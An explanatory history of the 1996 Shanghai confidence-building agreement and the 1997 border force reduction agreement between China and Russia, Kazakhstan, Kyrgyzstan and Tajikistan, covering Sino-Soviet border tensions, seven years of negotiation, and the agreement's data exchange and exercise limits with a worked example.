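# The 1996 and 1997 border military agreements between China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan

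## The armed border and the tools of arms control before 1989

In 1996 and 1997 China signed two military agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, its neighbours along the former Soviet–Chinese border. The first, on confidence building in the military field, restricts military exercises near the border and obliges the parties to announce large troop movements (*Agreement between Russian Federation, Republic of Kazakstan, Kyrgyz Republic, Republic of Tajikistan*, 1996). The five presidents signed it in Shanghai on 26 April 1996. The second, the Agreement on Mutual Reduction of Armed Forces in the Border Area, was signed in Moscow on 24 April 1997 and limits the troops and weapons that each side may keep within 100 km of the border. According to *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties also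 exchange figures on their forces in that zone, keep the figures secret from everyone else and check each other's compliance. The agreements draw interest mainly because China accepts data exchange and inspection on this border but declines both for its nuclear forces and publishes no count of its nuclear warheads.

### From alliance to fighting

China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950 but had fallen out by the early 1960s over revolutionary strategy, relations with the West and leadership of the communist movement. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Relationship* (1973), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, describes numerous small border incidents after 1960 and an open dispute from 1963 over Chinese claims to large parts of the Soviet Far East and Central Asia. The two governments held border talks in Beijing in 1964, but the Soviet side broke them off, convinced that Mao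 Zedong preferred to keep the tension alive. That October, China tested its first nuclear device and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power. His successors tried and failed to make peace with Beijing, and in 1965 they decided to reinforce the border.

Chinese forces near the border had not grown before that decision, and the agencies found no marked rise in incidents. They thought Moscow was preparing for a stronger China in the future, whose nuclear weapons might make it bolder on the ground. China took no specific countermeasures for four years. It was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and in 1967 and 1968 it even moved six divisions away from the region opposite the Soviet Far East, most to restore order in central China.

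The worst violence came in March 1969 on Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. The Treaty of Peking of 1860 had made the river the boundary. CNA, an American research institute, describes the islands as strategically meaningless, but Beijing cared about them because it saw the treaty as one of several "unequal treaties" that Russia had forced on a weak China. On 2 March Chinese troops fired on a Soviet border patrol and killed some 50 soldiers, apparently in response to earlier Soviet provocations, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington. Regular troops and artillery joined the fighting that month. The number of Chinese deaths is still disputed. The CIA estimated hundreds, while Soviet sources give 800 and Chinese sources 72.

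Over the following months, Beijing heard threats and rumours through many channels of a Soviet invasion or of strikes on China's nuclear weapons plants. In September 1969 Premier Zhou Enlai received his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, and agreed to calm the border and open talks. Both armies then held back, but the Soviet build-up continued.

### The forces on each side

The number of Soviet combat aircraft in the border region rose from about 200 in 1965 to about 1,150 in 1973. Over roughly the same period, the share of Soviet defence spending that went to forces on the Chinese border rose from about 3 to about 7 per cent, though several of the agencies that produced the estimate warned that its cost figures were shaky.

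The best estimates of troop numbers are American. After 1969, China claimed that a million Soviet soldiers were on the border, but US agencies thought this might be propaganda. Two later CIA documents cover the years around the peak: another joint estimate, *Soviet Strategy and Capabilities for Multitheater War* (1985), and a memorandum, *Possible Soviet Initiatives Along the Chinese Border* (1986).

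| Estimate | Soviet forces | Chinese forces |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1973 | 360,000 ground troops and 38 divisions near the border; five more divisions in Siberia | 1.4 million ground troops in the four northern military regions, most of them 480–800 km back |
| CIA, 1985 | About 500,000 troops in over 50 divisions in the eastern USSR, all but four divisions facing China | About four times the Soviet manpower and twice the divisions; most main units 150–300 km back |
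| CIA, 1986 | 600,000–700,000 ground and air troops (implied: the memo equates a cut of ten per cent with 60,000–70,000) | 1.7 million troops opposite the USSR and Mongolia; main forces 160–320 km back |

The rows measure slightly different things, and the division is a particularly imprecise unit. In 1973 only about 25 of the 43 Soviet divisions could have gone into action within three to five days; the others first needed more men and equipment. The CIA counted a division once its first elements arrived, while the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) waited until it had reached a certain strength.

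Estimates of Soviet troop numbers in Mongolia, a Soviet ally between the two powers, varied more. The CIA estimated 60,000 in 1986. Western diplomats cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Reduces Its Troops in Mongolia* (spring 1987) guessed 38,000. *Soviet Troops to Leave Mongolia in 2 Years*, a Reuters dispatch in the Los Angeles Times (1990), gave 65,000, which suggests that the CIA's estimate was close and the diplomats' was too low.

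### Why the balance was lopsided

China had more soldiers, but Soviet forces were better equipped. In 1973 the Soviet army kept around 12,000 tanks in the military districts facing China, including those in storage. The standard Chinese tank was a copy of a Soviet model from about 1950, and most Chinese aircraft were types that the Soviet air force considered obsolescent. China had no equivalent to the mobile nuclear missiles of the Soviet ground forces, and it based its aircraft so far from the border that it effectively conceded control of the air there. By 1985 Chinese forces in the area had a third more tanks, armoured carriers and aircraft than four years earlier, but the US agencies still judged that they were falling further behind.

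Geography favoured China, at least in the east. Habitable land in the Soviet Far East was a narrow band along the Amur and Ussuri rivers, and most of the region's cities, industry and garrisons lay in it, close to China. The Trans-Siberian Railway, which in 1973 was the only surface route that could supply an army there, ran through the same band. A long stretch of it was very near the border, and Chinese troops could have cut it there, most easily when the river froze in winter. Soviet commanders therefore had to defend well forward. China had no vital centres near the border, so it could keep its main forces far back, on the first ground that suited defence, and wait for an invader to reach them.

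West of Mongolia, the advantages were reversed. Only two secondary roads and a single-track railway connected the weak Chinese forces in Xinjiang with the rest of China, while Soviet supply lines were short.

Neither army had much to gain from a big war. The CIA's 1985 estimate called a Chinese attack "extremely unlikely". Soviet forces could probably have seized a strip of north-eastern China about 200 km deep quite quickly, but they would have needed reinforcements to hold the area around Harbin, 400 to 500 km from the border. An advance on Beijing would have required at least 100 divisions, about twice what Moscow had in the east, and many of the extra divisions would have had to come from the forces facing NATO.

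### The three obstacles and the 1989 summit

In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, named "three obstacles" to normal relations with Moscow: the Soviet forces along the border and in Mongolia, the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. Soviet leaders conceded little on any of them until Mikhail Gorbachev spoke in Vladivostok on 28 July 1986.

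Gorbachev announced that six regiments would leave Afghanistan by the end of the year. He suggested that the boundary on the border rivers could follow the main navigation channel, which opened the way to giving China many of some 700 disputed islands. He said that Moscow and Ulaanbaatar were discussing the withdrawal of a "considerable number" of Soviet troops from Mongolia, and he dropped the old condition that China first reassure the Mongolians, for example with a non-aggression pact. He also offered to discuss balanced cuts in land forces with Beijing. According to the CIA memorandum written two weeks later, no top Soviet leader had publicly endorsed such cuts since the build-up began. By the memorandum's assessment, the Soviet Union could have withdrawn a tenth of its troops in the area as a first gesture and still had a decisive local advantage.

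A Soviet division began leaving Mongolia in April 1987. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. DIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations*, an undated paper written after that agreement, forecast that within two to three years there would be a summit, a border agreement, and either an accord on military confidence building or the start of talks on force cuts. It gave most weight to Soviet pressure on Vietnam over Cambodia. It was right that relations would improve, although it also said that China's leaders still regarded the Soviet military as their main long-term danger.

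On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would do so "unilaterally", without waiting for the negotiations in Vienna (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988). About 200,000 of the cuts were to come from the "eastern" USSR, and in March 1989 Moscow added that it would withdraw three-quarters of its troops from Mongolia. Gorbachev travelled to Beijing in May 1989 for the first Sino-Soviet summit since 1959. In his state dinner address on 15 May, *Speech by Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989), he spoke of a common border of 7,500 km and of relations that now had a "solid, sound basis". Talks on the border forces opened that November, and in April 1990 the two governments signed guiding principles for them.

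Gorbachev's unilateral cuts were popular abroad but hard to check. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) credited Moscow with eliminating five of an announced 15 divisions east of the Urals, and noted that no Soviet official had specified which areas counted as "eastern". The plans for the tanks leaving Eastern Europe were even less clear. In January 1989 Marshal Akhromeyev had promised to destroy all of the first 5,000. In May the chief of the General Staff reserved the right to keep them, and US analysts saw signs that many would be stored east of the Urals, in the half of the country that faces China. Moscow had signed no agreement requiring the cuts, so it could change its plans without violating one.

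### Four basic tools

Arms control between armies that distrust each other relies on a few devices, and the later border agreements use all of them.

A *confidence-building measure* makes military activity more predictable without necessarily cutting any forces. Under the 1996 agreement, for instance, a side can still hold an exercise with more than 25,000 participants within 100 km of the border, but it must notify the other in writing at least ten days ahead and state the purpose, timetable, area and number of troops and tanks.

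A *ceiling* is the largest number of troops or weapons of one kind that a side may keep in a given area. It forces a side to make cuts only if negotiators set it below the number that side already has. Under a ceiling of 20,000 tanks, a side with 30,000 has to get rid of 10,000, while a side with 15,000 may add 5,000.

*Data exchange* is the regular, confidential handover of figures on troops and weapons. In the 1996 agreement it covers the ground forces, the air and air-defence forces and the border troops (the units that guard the frontier). The figures are self-reported, but false ones are risky because the other side can compare them with its own intelligence and the previous year's figures.

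*On-site inspection* allows officers of one side to visit the other's forces and check them. American officers made such a visit to a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, under European rules agreed in Stockholm the year before. Under the 1996 agreement, if a doubt arises, the side under question may decide "at its own discretion" whether to invite the other to come and look. Because the host can refuse, such a visit is not an inspection in the full sense.

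Each of these measures is weak alone. Nobody can tell whether a side is respecting a ceiling without knowing what forces it has, and inspectors need a declared figure to compare with their own count. Notice of exercises explains movements that would otherwise look like a breach.

### The European models

The first agreements to combine all four on a large scale were European, and they appeared while Soviet and Chinese diplomats were starting their own talks. On 19 November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery, so it had to cut far more. Each state provided a yearly list of its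 units, with their locations and weapons, and had to accept a quota of inspections at its declared sites.

Two days earlier a wider group of 34 states, including the neutral ones, had adopted the Vienna Document. This political commitment set no ceilings on forces but required a yearly exchange of military information, visits to check it, and 42 days' notice of large exercises. A 1992 revision set the thresholds at 9,000 troops or 250 tanks for notice and 13,000 troops or 300 tanks for inviting observers. Both pairs of numbers reappear in the 1996 agreement, which can hardly be a coincidence. For exercises, however, they trigger only voluntary steps in that agreement, and the compulsory thresholds are much higher.

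The CFE Treaty applied only west of the Urals, so it did not limit the Soviet forces facing China. Negotiators could not simply apply its equal ceilings to a strip along the Chinese border, because the strip would take in much of the Soviet army in the Far East, along with the railway and cities it was there to protect, but few of China's main units, which stood 150 km or more away. In 1986 the CIA had assessed a modest version, a belt 30 km deep that only border guards could enter. To comply, Moscow would have had to relocate some seven divisions, dismantle an extensive system of fortifications and leave long segments of the Trans-Siberian Railway unprotected. The agency thought Soviet leaders would seriously consider this only as part of a major political agreement. The zone the five states eventually chose is more than three times as deep, but it limits regular forces instead of banning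 them.

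## Seven years of negotiation, 1989 to 1996

Soviet and Chinese diplomats and officers began talks on the border forces in November 1989. According to Our China Story (2025), a Chinese history website, the two countries' leaders had agreed at the Beijing summit in May to reduce those forces to the minimum that normal good-neighbourly relations required. That formula contained no figure, and the negotiators took more than seven years to agree on one.

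Historians know fairly little about the bargaining. Both countries keep many of the documents secret, and Tagirova's *Defining the Borderlands*, a study of the parallel talks on the boundary itself, notes that diplomats who took part wrote most of the accounts. Soviet working papers cover the talks on forces in more detail up to April 1991, but they describe Chinese positions only as Soviet officials understood them.

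### The guiding principles of 1990

The two sides wanted to sign a set of principles first and leave the figures for later. In the second round, from 8 to 23 February 1990, they still disagreed on three points in the draft. An internal Soviet chart from that round, the Wilson Center's *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990), sets out both sides' positions on each point and suggests a compromise.

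| Issue | Soviet position | Chinese position | Suggested compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone of the cuts | Depth depends on the territory that the main opposing forces cover | Fairly narrow and equally deep on each side, about 200 km | "Comparable" zones, defined later, with a separate agreement for regions with special conditions |
| Moving weapons away from the border | Counts as a reduction | Should not appear in the text | Destruction, dismantling, civilian conversion or "other means" |
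| Military facilities | Exempt | Subject to reduction | Units that are cut make their facilities unusable or convert them to civilian use by agreed dates |

China's objection to withdrawal is understandable, because Soviet troops could have moved their tanks a few hundred kilometres by train and brought them back in a crisis. The demand about facilities probably had the same purpose, since an army can return sooner if its barracks, depots and airfields are intact. The suggested compromise on weapons gave China very little, because "other means" included withdrawal, according to a note on the chart. The chart was for a Soviet inter-agency working group, so the Chinese negotiators may never have seen that note.

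The zone mattered most. Its depth determined who would have to make cuts, because most of China's main units stood much further back than the Soviet forces in the east. Suppose, for illustration, that each side had 30 divisions, and that 25 of the Soviet ones but only five of the Chinese ones were within 200 km of the border. A ceiling of 20 divisions in that zone would force the Soviet army to remove five and require no Chinese cuts. If the zone on the Chinese side were deep enough to include all 30 divisions, China would have to remove ten. In arguing about the zone's depth, the two delegations were therefore also arguing about whether the side with more forces near the border should make the larger cuts.

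Four Soviet drafts of the article on zones, held in the University of Maryland's *Draft Versions of Article 4 of Soviet-Chinese Border Security Negotiations* (1986), show how far Moscow was willing to go. The archive's date is almost certainly wrong, because the talks had not begun in 1986 and one draft matches the compromise of February 1990 nearly word for word. Three of the drafts avoid promising equal depth. The fourth, labelled "Extreme Position", promises it, but a footnote limits this to the western part of the border, where the two armies' deployments were comparable. In the eastern part, where most of the Soviet forces were, Soviet negotiators would rely on a vague sentence about regions with "special conditions", which appears in all four drafts.

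The foreign ministers signed the agreement on guiding principles in Moscow on 24 April 1990, during a visit by the Chinese premier, Li Peng. Li had ordered the suppression of the Beijing protests the year before, and the two governments' ideological differences were growing. *The Soviet Union and China Signed an Agreement* (1990), a Washington Post report printed in the Roanoke Times, described the signing as a goodwill gesture that drew attention away from those differences.

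The agreement committed both governments to build confidence along the border and to make mutual cuts, with the aim of reducing forces to the minimum level. It did not settle how to make the cuts. A Soviet plan from the following weeks, the University of Maryland's *Internal Soviet Guide for Planned Sino-Soviet Border Security Negotiations in 1990* (1990), still lists the forces to be cut, the zones, the size and timing of the cuts, and the means of monitoring as matters for negotiation. The 1996 agreement, reached after the Soviet Union had dissolved, nevertheless cites the earlier agreement's principles in its preamble as its guide.

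### Which forces to count, and where

The Soviet planners wanted the main negotiations to open in Moscow by October 1990. They planned four or five rounds a year, each lasting four to six weeks, with one working group for the cuts and another for confidence-building measures and monitoring. Under their plan, the delegations would first list the types of forces to be cut, then exchange data on them, and only then define the zones. Later rounds would cover the size of the cuts, the timetable and the monitoring.

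This order would have let Moscow learn about the Chinese army before committing itself to a zone. The planners proposed that each side disclose the organisation, location, personnel and weapons of its forces across whole military districts. China would have reported on the Lanzhou, Beijing and Shenyang districts, which covered most of northern China, including the capital. The Soviet Union would have reported on the Far East and Trans-Baikal districts and part of Turkestan, but not on its islands and peninsulas in the Pacific or on the Maritime Territory around Vladivostok. Moscow was thus asking for figures on Chinese forces far from the border while withholding figures on some of its own forces next to it.

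The planners expected China to resist. It had repeatedly mentioned zones of 100 to 200 km, and they thought it might ask to limit the data exchange to those zones. They prepared a smaller package that replaced the Lanzhou district with Xinjiang and included only the northern part of the Beijing district. If China refused that too, the two sides could first agree on the zones and then exchange data only within them.

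The five states agreed on roughly this last option. Under the 1996 agreement, each side reports only its forces in the 100-kilometre zone, and the article on data makes no exception for the Maritime Territory. One hundred kilometres was the lowest figure in the range China had mentioned. China could therefore exchange data without reporting most of its main units, if they were still where American analysts had placed them in the 1980s.

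Moscow had reasons to accept the narrow zone. Once it had conceded equal depth, 100 km was better for it than 200, because more of its units would fall outside. China gave up its higher opening figure for the depth. Equal ceilings required larger cuts from Russia, which had more forces in the zone, but the cuts turned out to be modest. According to FAS, the 1997 agreement lets troops stay where they are, sets the same tank ceiling for both sides, and was expected to reduce Russian forces in the zone by 15 per cent.

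The parties also had to decide which types of forces to count. They set separate rules for naval vessels on the border rivers. The list for the data exchange omits strategic missile forces, which kept China's nuclear arsenal out of it. It also omits military facilities, although China had wanted the cuts to include them.

The parties left the question of how intrusive monitoring should be until last. The Soviet plan assigned monitoring to a working group but suggested no method. In 1996 the parties agreed only on questions and voluntary visits, and the 1997 agreement added compulsory inspections. The delay makes some sense, since inspectors check compliance with limits, and until 1997 there were no limits on the number of troops or weapons in the zone.

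### China's proposal for a single agreement

In the third round, held in Moscow in April 1991, the Chinese delegation asked to change the method and draft one general agreement covering both the cuts and the confidence-building measures. It also wanted a political clause in which each side promised not to use its border forces to attack the other. Each side would write its own draft, and they would begin merging the drafts in Beijing in mid-June. The Chinese delegation warned that the text would take much time and effort and that agreeing on the figures would take a long time.

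In *Third Round of Soviet-Chinese Negotiations*, Kireyev and Krivitsky (1991) advised Moscow to accept the proposal. They thought it fitted their existing instructions, provided that the new text was based on the principles of 1990. The non-attack clause, one of China's main requests, survived the end of the Soviet Union and the decision to split the agreement in two, and became Article 1 of the 1996 agreement.

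G. V. Kireyev, a diplomat and China specialist, later published a memoir of the boundary negotiations. In a review, the Russian ambassador Vorobyov singles out its account of the search for wording that both sides could accept, however long that took. The 1990 drafts show the same approach, using words such as "comparable" and "other means" that allowed the talks to continue while each side kept its own interpretation.

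### Four states on one side of the table

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its border with China passed to Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The four formed a joint delegation and resumed the talks with China in 1992. The 1996 agreement has five signatures but only two parties, China and the four other states, which are together called the Joint Party. The five states' representatives at the United Nations circulated the text in *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues, 1996).

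This arrangement spared China four separate negotiations, each of which could have reopened what it had already agreed with Moscow. It also simplified the rules. When China invites the other side to observe an exercise, for example, the four states may together send at most six observers, whereas four separate treaties with the same rule would have allowed 24.

Equal ceilings would also have been hard to justify between China and a state as small as Kyrgyzstan or Tajikistan. They were plausible only if the four former Soviet states counted as one party, and even then almost entirely because of Russia. The 1997 agreement allows the Joint Party 3,900 tanks, of which 3,810 are Russia's and 90 are for the other three states combined.

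In return, the four had to agree among themselves on a common position and on how to divide any shared ceiling before they could agree with China. All four also had to complete their domestic procedures before the 1996 agreement could enter into force, so a delay in one country would hold it up for everyone.

The rules for leaving are less strict. Any of the four states in the Joint Party may withdraw with six months' notice, and the agreement continues as long as China and at least one of them remain. If Tajikistan left, for instance, China would still have the same obligations towards Russia. Either China or the Joint Party as a whole can end the agreement with six months' notice.

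Russia seems to have been the senior partner. In February 1997, about eleven weeks before the signing in Moscow, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the three Central Asian leaders about Russia's plan to sign an agreement with China on reducing border forces. He proposed that all five leaders sign it, as they had signed the 1996 agreement in Shanghai (RFE/RL 1997, citing the Interfax news agency). Officials may well have settled this beforehand, but the letter suggests that Russia was handling the final stage and getting its partners to join.

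### Settling the boundary

The states negotiated the boundary itself in separate talks, which the Soviet Union and China had resumed in 1987. Those two countries signed the *Agreement on the Eastern Section of the Boundary* (1991) on 16 May 1991. It placed the line in the middle of the main channel of the border rivers, as Gorbachev had suggested in Vladivostok. It left some stretches unsettled and did not mention Zhenbao, the island where the fighting of 1969 began. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese, Soviets Sign Border Pact, Bypass Disputed Island* quotes a Chinese official confirming that the two sides had discussed the island. Russia ratified the agreement in February 1992, according to doc.surf's *1991 Sino-Soviet Border Agreement*, a copy of an encyclopedia article.

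On 3 September 1994 Yeltsin and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, oversaw the settlement of the Russian–Chinese border west of Mongolia, a stretch of about 55 km in the Altai Mountains. The agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中华人民共和国和俄罗斯联邦关于中俄国界西段的协定*, 1994) came into force on 17 October 1995. The two countries did not settle the islands where the Amur and Ussuri meet, or another island in the upper Argun, until 14 October 2004, as Vorobyov recounts. The Los Angeles Times (1994) had prematurely reported that the last dispute over their land border was over.

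The Central Asian states each made their own boundary agreements with China, building on earlier talks in which Soviet and Chinese negotiators had gone through the whole border from Mongolia to Afghanistan. Kazakhstan signed an agreement in April 1994 and Kyrgyzstan in July 1996, but Tajikistan did not sign its first until 1999.

When the five presidents met in Shanghai in April 1996, parts of the border were still in dispute, but this did not prevent an agreement on forces. A zone 100 km deep has to be measured from a border line, though a few disputed islands or a disputed mountain valley hardly change its area. The boundary talks helped mainly by making a war over territory less likely, which made it safer to limit troops near the border.

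They also attracted most of the opposition. The demarcation required Russia to transfer several pieces of land to China, and politicians in the Russian Far East objected strongly. Yevgeny Nazdratenko, governor of the Maritime Territory, travelled to China with Yeltsin in 1996 and afterwards called the demarcation talks "morally difficult". Alexander Panov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, dismissed the region's protests over the border and Chinese immigration, and did not think they could derail relations with China (both men's remarks are in the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Versus the Far East on Russo-Chinese Border*).

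### The military accords of 1994

Russia and China concluded two accords in 1994 that dealt directly with military risks. One, signed by the defence ministers in July, aimed to prevent dangerous military activity, meaning accidents or careless acts by troops near the border that the other side could mistake for hostility. The 1996 agreement has an article on the same subject that applies to all five states and covers damage from lasers and radio jamming, as well as shells that stray across the border.

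In September, on the day of the western boundary agreement, Yeltsin and Jiang pledged that their countries would no longer aim nuclear missiles at each other or use force against each other. They also agreed to further talks on cutting forces to a minimum level. The missile pledge was weak arms control because it required no data or inspections and was easy to reverse, since missile crews can enter new targets without the other side seeing it. But it made the two governments' intentions clearer, and it kept nuclear weapons in a separate political promise, outside the talks on tanks and troops.

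### Two agreements instead of one

The single agreement that China had proposed in 1991 was never signed. On 25 April 1996, the day before the Shanghai signing, Jiang said that China was still negotiating border force reductions with Russia and hoped for an agreement soon. A Russian source quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Statement on the Sino-Russian Border* called the talks friendly but "complicated". The agreement the five presidents signed the next day contained the confidence-building measures, the data exchange and the non-attack clause, but no ceilings.

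The split most likely happened because these parts were ready and the figures were not. The parties could agree to announce large exercises or hand over data without first deciding how many tanks each might keep. The ceilings were harder to agree on because the parties had to decide how much Russia would cut, and the four members of the Joint Party had to share out whatever total they accepted. China had predicted in 1991 that the figures would take a long time.

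Yeltsin's visit to China also gave the negotiators a deadline. The principles of 1990 and the agreements of 1996 and 1997 were all signed in the last week of April, during a visit by one country's leader to the other. Leaders need something to sign at a summit, and in 1996 the confidence-building agreement was available.

Signing the Shanghai agreement first meant that the troop cuts might never follow. Panov nonetheless presented it as valuable in itself and called it a de facto non-aggression pact. He said a treaty on troop reductions was the likely next step, and the five presidents signed one within a year. The Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) reports that Russian officials also contrasted the treaty with the expansion of military blocs, an obvious reference to NATO's plans to admit new members in Eastern Europe.

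## The 1996 Shanghai agreement and its limits on military activity

The 1996 agreement has sixteen articles and an annex, and nearly all its obligations concern a zone extending 100 km on each side of the border. Each side must report annually on the forces it has there, keep its exercises below a fixed size, announce the larger permitted ones and answer the other side's questions, but neither has to remove any troops.

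Many of the Shanghai agreement's rules follow the Vienna Document, the European code of military openness. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan all took part in its second edition, the *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). China, the fifth signatory of the Shanghai agreement, did not. The differences between the two texts are a fair guide to how much openness the five states would accept on this border.

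### The yearly data exchange

Under Article 3, each side reports the number of its personnel and of its main types of weapons in the zone. The first report was due 60 days after the agreement entered into force. Every later report is due by 15 December and must give the figures as of 1 January of the following year, so each side has to state them at least 17 days in advance. The CSCE text has the same two dates.

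The English text that Qin and colleagues circulated at the United Nations refers to a list of "basic categories" as an inseparable part of the agreement, but it does not include the list. The ratification law of the Republic of Kazakhstan (1996), dated 24 December 1996, does. The list is an annex with nine definitions and two blank forms. One form is for personnel, in thousands, and has rows for the ground forces, the air force, the air-defence aviation and the border troops. The other is for weapons:

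- battle tanks, with a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn through a full circle
- armoured combat vehicles that carry a rifle squad
- artillery of 122 mm or more, including mortars and rocket launchers
- launchers for tactical missiles with a range of up to 500 km
- combat aircraft, except those for basic training
- reconnaissance and electronic warfare aircraft
- combat helicopters
- the armoured vehicles and combat helicopters of the border troops, each on a separate line

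The three columns on each form cover the whole zone, the eastern part and the western part. A completed return contains 42 numbers, 16 of which are sums of the others.

Some of the definitions leave gaps. The border troops do not include the units that check travellers at the crossings. Missiles with a range of more than 500 km are not reported. A 120-mm mortar counts under the Vienna Document, where the threshold is 100 mm, but not on the Chinese border. It is also unclear how to count soldiers. The heading of the personnel form seems to refer to authorised strength, meaning the number of posts, while the definition refers to servicemen on active duty. The two figures could differ a lot in an undermanned division, and many of the Soviet divisions facing China had been undermanned.

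Under the annex, each side measures the 100 km at right angles to the border line, which it may place where it believes the border runs. Russia and China could therefore exchange figures without first agreeing who owned the islands near Khabarovsk.

The Shanghai agreement differs most from the European rules in requiring less detail. Under the Vienna Document, a state lists every formation and combat unit down to the regiment, with its name, place in the chain of command, headquarters location, authorised strength and weapons, and supplies photographs of each type of weapon. The Shanghai forms require only totals. If Russia reported 2,000 tanks in the eastern part, for example, Chinese officers could not tell from the form whether the tanks were near Vladivostok or Blagoveshchensk, which are more than 1,000 km apart by road. A total for such a long border is also hard to check, because no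 single garrison's count can confirm or refute it.

The figures are confidential, and neither side may pass them to a third party without the other's consent. The same rule covers anything a side learns while carrying out the agreement, which would include answers to its questions and what its observers see at an exercise. The rule still binds both sides if the agreement ends. Otherwise, a government could collect its neighbour's figures for years, withdraw with six months' notice and publish them. Each side has only its own intelligence to check the other's figures against, whereas reports under the Vienna Document go to all the participating states, so dozens of governments can compare them with what they know.

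### Exercises and troop movements

Articles 4 to 6 ban some military activities, require notice of others and provide for inviting observers. The table gives the thresholds that apply within the 100-kilometre zone in the eastern and western parts of the border. The eastern part is the long Russian–Chinese border east of Mongolia, and the western part covers the short Russian–Chinese stretch west of Mongolia and China's borders with the Central Asian states.

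| Rule | Eastern part | Western part |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise banned | More than 40,000 participants | More than 4,000 participants or 50 tanks |
| Exercise allowed only once a year | More than 25,000 participants | Already banned |
| Compulsory notice of an exercise | More than 25,000 participants | Already banned |
| Voluntary notice of an exercise | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Already banned |
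| Observers: compulsory invitation | 35,000 troops | Already banned |
| Observers: reciprocal invitation | 25,000 troops | Already banned |
| Observers: voluntary, reciprocal invitation | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Already banned |
| Compulsory notice of troops temporarily entering the zone | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Same |
| Compulsory notice of a call-up of reservists | 9,000 reservists | Same |
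| Live firing within 15 km of the border | At most one regiment | Same |
| New units within 10 km of the border | Border troops only | Same |

Notices must arrive at least ten days ahead and invitations at least 30 days ahead. The invited side may send at most six observers. Both sides also promise not to hold exercises directed against each other, but the text doesn't define when an exercise counts as such, so in practice the numerical limits have to serve as the test.

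The 1994 Vienna Document of the OSCE (formerly the CSCE) was in force in Europe when the five presidents met. It allowed a state one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every two years, and up to three a year with between 25,000 and 40,000. Both Shanghai limits are stricter, although they apply to a much smaller area. The Shanghai rules on openness are far more lenient. Notifying the other states of exercises and inviting observers was voluntary at the European thresholds and compulsory only at thresholds two to three times as high, and the notice period was cut from 42 days to ten. At least some of the five governments apparently found it easier to give up large exercises than to let foreigners see medium-sized ones.

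The rules have other gaps. In the eastern part, the compulsory thresholds for exercises are based only on troop numbers, while the European limits also counted tanks. An army could therefore exercise with 24,000 troops and any number of tanks without telling the other side, as long as the units were already in the zone. The duty to report troops entering the zone covers only temporary entry. If a side moved a division into the zone permanently, more than 10 km from the border, it would not have to give notice in peacetime, and the division would first appear in the next December's figures. An exercise 110 km from the border is free of all compulsory limits, even though an army could cover that distance in a day or two.

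### A worked example

Suppose that Russia plans an exercise with 30,000 troops near Khabarovsk, in the eastern part, to begin on 1 September. Of these troops, 12,000 are stationed outside the zone and will start moving into it on 20 August. The exercise is legal because it is below 40,000, provided that Russia has not already held one with more than 25,000 participants in the eastern part that year. It sets off the following steps:

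- **By 2 August**, Russia sends China a written invitation to observe. It gives the starting date and length of the exercise, the time and place of the observers' arrival and departure, the equipment they will have, and the arrangements for transport and lodging.
- **By 10 August**, Russia gives written notice that 12,000 troops will enter the zone, since the threshold for such movements is 9,000.
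- **By 22 August**, Russia gives notice of the exercise itself. The notice states its purpose, timetable, area and level of command, the total number of troops and of units of regiment size or larger, and the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy guns, aircraft, helicopters and tactical missile launchers.
- **Also by 22 August**, China replies to the invitation if its observers are due on 1 September. If it does not reply, Russia may assume that nobody is coming.
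- **On 1 September**, the exercise begins, with up to six Chinese observers. China pays for their journey to the agreed arrival point and Russia for their stay. They must keep to Russian rules on where they may go. Within 15 km of the border, no more than one regiment may fire live ammunition.
- **For the rest of the year**, Russia may not hold another exercise of more than 25,000 in the eastern part. The agreement does not specify whether a year means a calendar year or twelve months.

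With 30,000 troops, Russia must invite observers, but only "on a reciprocal basis", which presumably means that it can expect the same from China and may stop inviting them if China does not do so. With 35,000, the duty would be unconditional. With 24,000, Russia would not have to invite observers or announce the exercise, although it would still have to report the 12,000 troops coming in from outside.

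For exercises large enough to require observers, the invitation gives the first warning, because it is due 20 days before the notice. A European state planning the same exercise would have had to list it in a calendar by 15 November of the previous year and send a detailed notice by 21 July.

### Bans instead of observers in the west

The steps in the example cannot occur west of Mongolia without breaking the agreement. Exercises there are capped at 4,000 troops and 50 tanks, while the lowest threshold for announcing an exercise, even voluntarily, is 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. The thresholds for observers are higher still. The duties to report troop movements and call-ups of reservists do apply there, because their thresholds count troops entering or mobilising in the zone, whether or not they take part in an exercise.

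The cap also applies to exercises held "separately or together", so states in the Joint Party probably cannot each use the full allowance in a combined exercise. If Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan each sent 2,500 troops to the same manoeuvres near the Chinese border, they would exceed the cap by 1,000.

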